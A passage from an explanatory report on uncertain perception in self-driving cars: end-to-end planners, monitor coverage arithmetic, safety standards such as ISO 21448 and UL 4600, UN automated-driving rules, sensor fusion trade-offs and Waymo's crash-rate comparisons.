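All of these results come from a simulator, with few scenarios and mostly stationary obstacles. The method also assumes that the cloud model's answer is right if it arrives in time. A bigger limitation for safety is that the sampled scenes contain only obstacles the car has detected. A missed pedestrian appears in none of them, so the expected gain from looking again can be zero when a second look is most needed. SIGMA can rank the uncertainties the detector reports, but it needs a separate check for objects the detector missed.

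### When one network maps sensors to a trajectory

Some vehicles and robots use an end-to-end network, which takes sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands directly. Kahn and colleagues' robots were close to this design, because their networks predicted collisions from images without drawing bounding boxes. An end-to-end network has no detection threshold between perception and planning, so faint evidence of a pedestrian can still influence the path.

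The same change removes the box variance, the class probabilities and the list of objects that engineers would use to find a fault. They can also no longer replay a frame at a lower threshold. Roberts and colleagues similarly note that the uncertainty in end-to-end trackers stays inside the network, where it is hard to check or pass on. *Fare* (2025) notes that navigation networks trained to imitate people give no warning before they fail, and adds a way to detect an approaching failure.

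An end-to-end network can output several possible paths, each with a probability. It needs several because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right gives a path through the obstacle. If the network learned by imitating drivers, a probability of 0.95 for "continue" estimates how often drivers would continue in such a scene, not how likely the road is to be clear. The probability can be high because the network missed a pedestrian.

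Engineers can run an ensemble and compare the planned paths, as Grewal and colleagues did with steering angles. Any disagreement is then about the plan itself, so engineers don't need a separate calculation to find out whether it matters. However, the road may not be clear even when the paths agree. McAllister and colleagues favoured adding outputs for boxes or occupied space, which let engineers see some errors again. Engineers still can't tell from these outputs whether the network used that information to plan, because it can mark a pedestrian correctly in one output and still plan a path through her in another.

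## Arguing that a system is safe despite uncertain perception

Before a manufacturer sells a self-driving car, its engineers have to argue that the remaining perception errors are unlikely to hurt anyone. Research papers often present uncertainty estimates as part of that argument. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) object in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that these papers rarely explain how the estimates would prevent a failure. They quote one paper that calls such estimates "a prerequisite" for using neural networks in safety-critical applications. Aravantinos, who worked for a self-driving company, and Schlicht, who worked for Volkswagen, supply the missing steps from safety engineering.

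### From a hazard to an alarm

Safety engineers start with the whole vehicle, because a neural network is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. They list the hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, and set a safety goal for each. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, grades these goals from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. Engineers then derive requirements for individual components from these goals, such as requiring a detector to find pedestrians within a certain range.

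If engineers cannot make failures rare enough before release, they add a safety mechanism, which detects faults during operation and reacts to them. An uncertainty estimate can detect faults, but engineers first have to list the ones it should detect. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that "missed object" is too vague for such a list. Missing a pedestrian has different consequences from missing a bicycle, so the two should be listed as separate faults. The same is true of heading errors of 5 and 10 degrees.

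A mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it detects. PLUM, the method that compares a detection's features with those of known classes, rejected between 56 and 86 per cent of the detections in photographs of unfamiliar objects. That is roughly its coverage for faults in which the detector gives an unknown object a familiar label. Its coverage is zero for unknown objects that the detector ignored.

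An alarm also has to lead to a reaction that works, so

remaining failure rate = fault rate × (1 − coverage × share of alarms with a successful reaction).

If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the monitor catches 90 per cent of the misses and the car reacts successfully to 80 per cent of those alarms, the rate of unhandled misses is 0.28 in 1,000, or about 1 in 3,600. The monitor therefore reduces the rate by a factor of less than four. The factor would be ten if the car reacted successfully to every alarm.

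### The estimate can fail too

Coverage is a measured quantity, and it can be much lower in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a car encounters 100,000 pedestrians, 1 per cent of them in dense fog:

| Conditions | Pedestrians | Missed by the detector | Coverage of the monitor | Misses without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99,000 | 99 | 95% | 5 |
| Dense fog | 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 80 |
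| Total | 100,000 | 199 | 57% | 85 |

Engineers who measured coverage only in clear weather would expect about 10 misses without an alarm, not 85. Such a drop in coverage is plausible when the same network produces both the detection and the uncertainty estimate, since a gap in the training data can affect both.

Engineers also need many failures to show that a monitor has high coverage. If it catches 29 out of 29 pedestrians that the perception system missed, they can be 95 per cent confident that its coverage is at least 90 per cent. To show at least 99 per cent coverage with the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. These must be separate pedestrians, not repeated frames of one, and engineers need a separate set of misses for each condition in which coverage might differ.

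Aravantinos and Schlicht consider such counts more promising than establishing whether an uncertainty of 0.3 is realistic, because nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a single detection. This makes sense for an alarm, since the car either reacts or does not. But the count has to include false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would have perfect coverage. Trackers and planners also use the size of the uncertainty, so engineers still have to check its calibration.

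Safety engineers usually estimate failure rates for random hardware faults, such as a chip that fails once in many hours of use. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same input produces the same fault every time, so engineers fix the ones they find and follow a strict development process to avoid others. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks fall between these two cases. A network may detect a pedestrian and then miss the same pedestrian a few pixels to the left, and nobody can predict which shifts will cause this. A failure rate makes sense for such errors, but it makes less sense when the network misses a mattress every time, because the rate then depends on how often the car encounters mattresses.

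### What the standards ask for

In Tempe, the car's software reported no fault before the car hit the pedestrian. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses this kind of hazard, in which every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. Its introduction lists failure to perceive the environment correctly as one cause. Engineers following the standard look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a wet lens, and evaluate the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They can improve the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to a driver. After release, they monitor the vehicles for new problems.

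In an example from UL, a safety company that offers assessments, camera images blur slightly at 60 miles per hour. Engineers would have to check whether the detector still finds objects as well as at lower speeds. If not, they could train it on images taken at different speeds or fit a better camera.

In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues connect this standard to uncertainty by arguing that calibrated confidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios. That is true if the car responds safely to an unfamiliar input, or if engineers later examine the recording and add the scenario to their tests. When the system is confident but wrong, it doesn't flag the input, so the scenario remains unknown.

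ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a neural network that monitors a detector needs its own safety evidence. One clause concerns requirements "to manage uncertainty", and others cover data, testing and retraining. Vehicle hazard analysis is left to other standards. Because AI changes quickly and has so many uses, ISO did not set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own safety argument and re-evaluate it periodically while the vehicles are in use. ISO has marked both ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) and ISO 21448 (2022) for revision, but these editions are still current.

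*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision. The central requirement of UL 4600, a standard for such vehicles, is a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to UL (2023), the case must include a credible argument that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within its operational design domain, using whatever sensors it has. The standard does not require lidar or a fixed number of test miles, but the argument must cover each software update.

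A small part of such a case might concern pedestrians in fog. Suppose tests show that the detector finds them reliably at 30 metres, and the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². At 12 m/s (27 mph), it travels 6 metres before braking and 24 while braking, a total of 30 metres. The engineers could claim that the car will stop in time if it drives no faster than 12 m/s in fog. They would need evidence that the monitor recognises fog of that density, that the car slows to 12 m/s before it needs to be able to stop within 30 metres, and that the detector also finds children and people in dark clothes reliably at that distance. An uncertainty estimate might support the first of these points, but it would give little support to the other two.

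UL 4600 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. When its first edition came out in 2020, Underwriters Laboratories stated that it contained no pass/fail criteria for safety. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and accept different levels of risk, and an assessor who did not know which failures to ask about could be satisfied with a weak argument.

### Which rules are binding?

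ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need to have an audited safety management system and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data, and manufacturers must monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use. A co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, said the drafts rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

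The rules come in two versions with different legal force. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) told those countries on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. Once in force, it will bind the countries that have not opted out.

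The other version is a technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation takes effect only through each country's rulemaking, so it does not directly bind American manufacturers. They can still face a recall if NHTSA finds a defect. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a proposed federal law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case for automated trucks that cross state lines.

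### More kinds of sensor, or better cameras?

All of these arguments are easier to make if the car's perception is less uncertain. Waymo's driverless cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras, and engineers disagree about which approach is safer.

Combining several kinds of sensor can make a system safer because they fail in different conditions. Darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar, and radar works in fog that blocks both. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that redundancy reduces failures only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a van that hides the pedestrian from both, both sensors miss about 1 pedestrian in 10,000. That rate is a hundred times higher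 than if all their misses were independent, though still ten times lower than for either sensor alone.

The argument for using only cameras starts from the fact that sensors can disagree. Radar may report a stationary object where the camera shows an empty road, and the car has to choose which sensor to trust. In the table, each sensor is assumed to miss 1 object in 1,000 and report one ghost object every 1,000 km, independently of the others.

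| Rule | Objects missed | Ghosts per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Brake only if both do | 2 in 1,000 | almost none |

The second rule doubles the phantom braking and the third doubles the misses. ISO 21448 also lists the rules of thumb used to combine sensors as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour. Every extra sensor needs its own alignment and training data. In tests, Dong and colleagues found that a small error in correcting lidar for the car's movement can badly degrade a detector's performance.

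Supporters of cameras can add that traffic lights, signs and brake lights are designed for human eyes, so a car needs excellent camera perception in any case. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, which can then record rare scenes for training. When a camera cannot see far, the car can slow down, as a careful human driver does.

The objection about disagreement is strongest against fixed rules like those in the table. Software that estimates how reliable each sensor currently is can do better. Suppose the odds that a radar echo comes from a stopped car and not from a bridge are 1 to 10. On a clear day, a camera image of an empty road might be 50 times more likely if the road is empty than if a stopped car is there. This changes the odds to 1 to 500, so the vehicle can drive on. In dense fog, the same image might be only 1.5 times more likely. The odds are then 1 to 15, or a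 probability of about 6 per cent, which is high enough to justify slowing down. The disagreement between the sensors is informative here, but only if the reliability estimates are right.

More training data mainly reduces epistemic uncertainty. It cannot make a pedestrian visible to a camera when fog has removed the contrast. A camera-only car therefore has to detect when it cannot see, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software fails to do this. The evidence so far, including Dong and colleagues' snow tests, suggests that using different types of sensors protects better in bad conditions, provided that the network has been trained on data recorded in such conditions.

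Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates cannot settle the dispute, because the systems differ in several ways that could each affect those rates. Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel in selected cities and can request help from remote staff, while Tesla's driver assistance works on many more roads under a driver's supervision.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

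| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US law requires, and include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The human figures come from police records, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, an estimated 32 per cent. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 per cent. The airbag figures are not adjusted and still show a reduction of 82 per cent, so the result does not depend on the adjustment.

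An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, its crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study covers an earlier period and includes crashes without injuries, so its figure does not contradict Waymo's.

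These are strong results for the whole system on the streets where it operates. Waymo recorded 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. That would be hard to achieve with a detector that often missed people. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, and they made up nearly half of its injury crashes. Some may have happened because a Waymo car braked for a ghost object, but the totals do not show which car was in front or why it slowed.

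Waymo relies on its safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether its cars are safe enough. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching the competent driver in the UN rules. The data also combine many software versions, and a new version could introduce a fault. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version that doubled the risk would cause, on average, less than one extra injury crash in its first million miles.

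Deaths are too rare for Waymo to compare separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one.

Rare conditions present the same difficulty. The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow, so the data contain almost no evidence about driving in it. Suppose the cars drove 0.1 per cent of their miles in dense fog, and human drivers crashed in fog at their average rate. Human drivers would have had about one injury crash in those 271,300 miles. If Waymo's detector were so overconfident in fog that its cars crashed five times as often, they would have had about five. Adding four crashes to the roughly 180 that Waymo recorded would still leave the overall reduction at 82 per cent.
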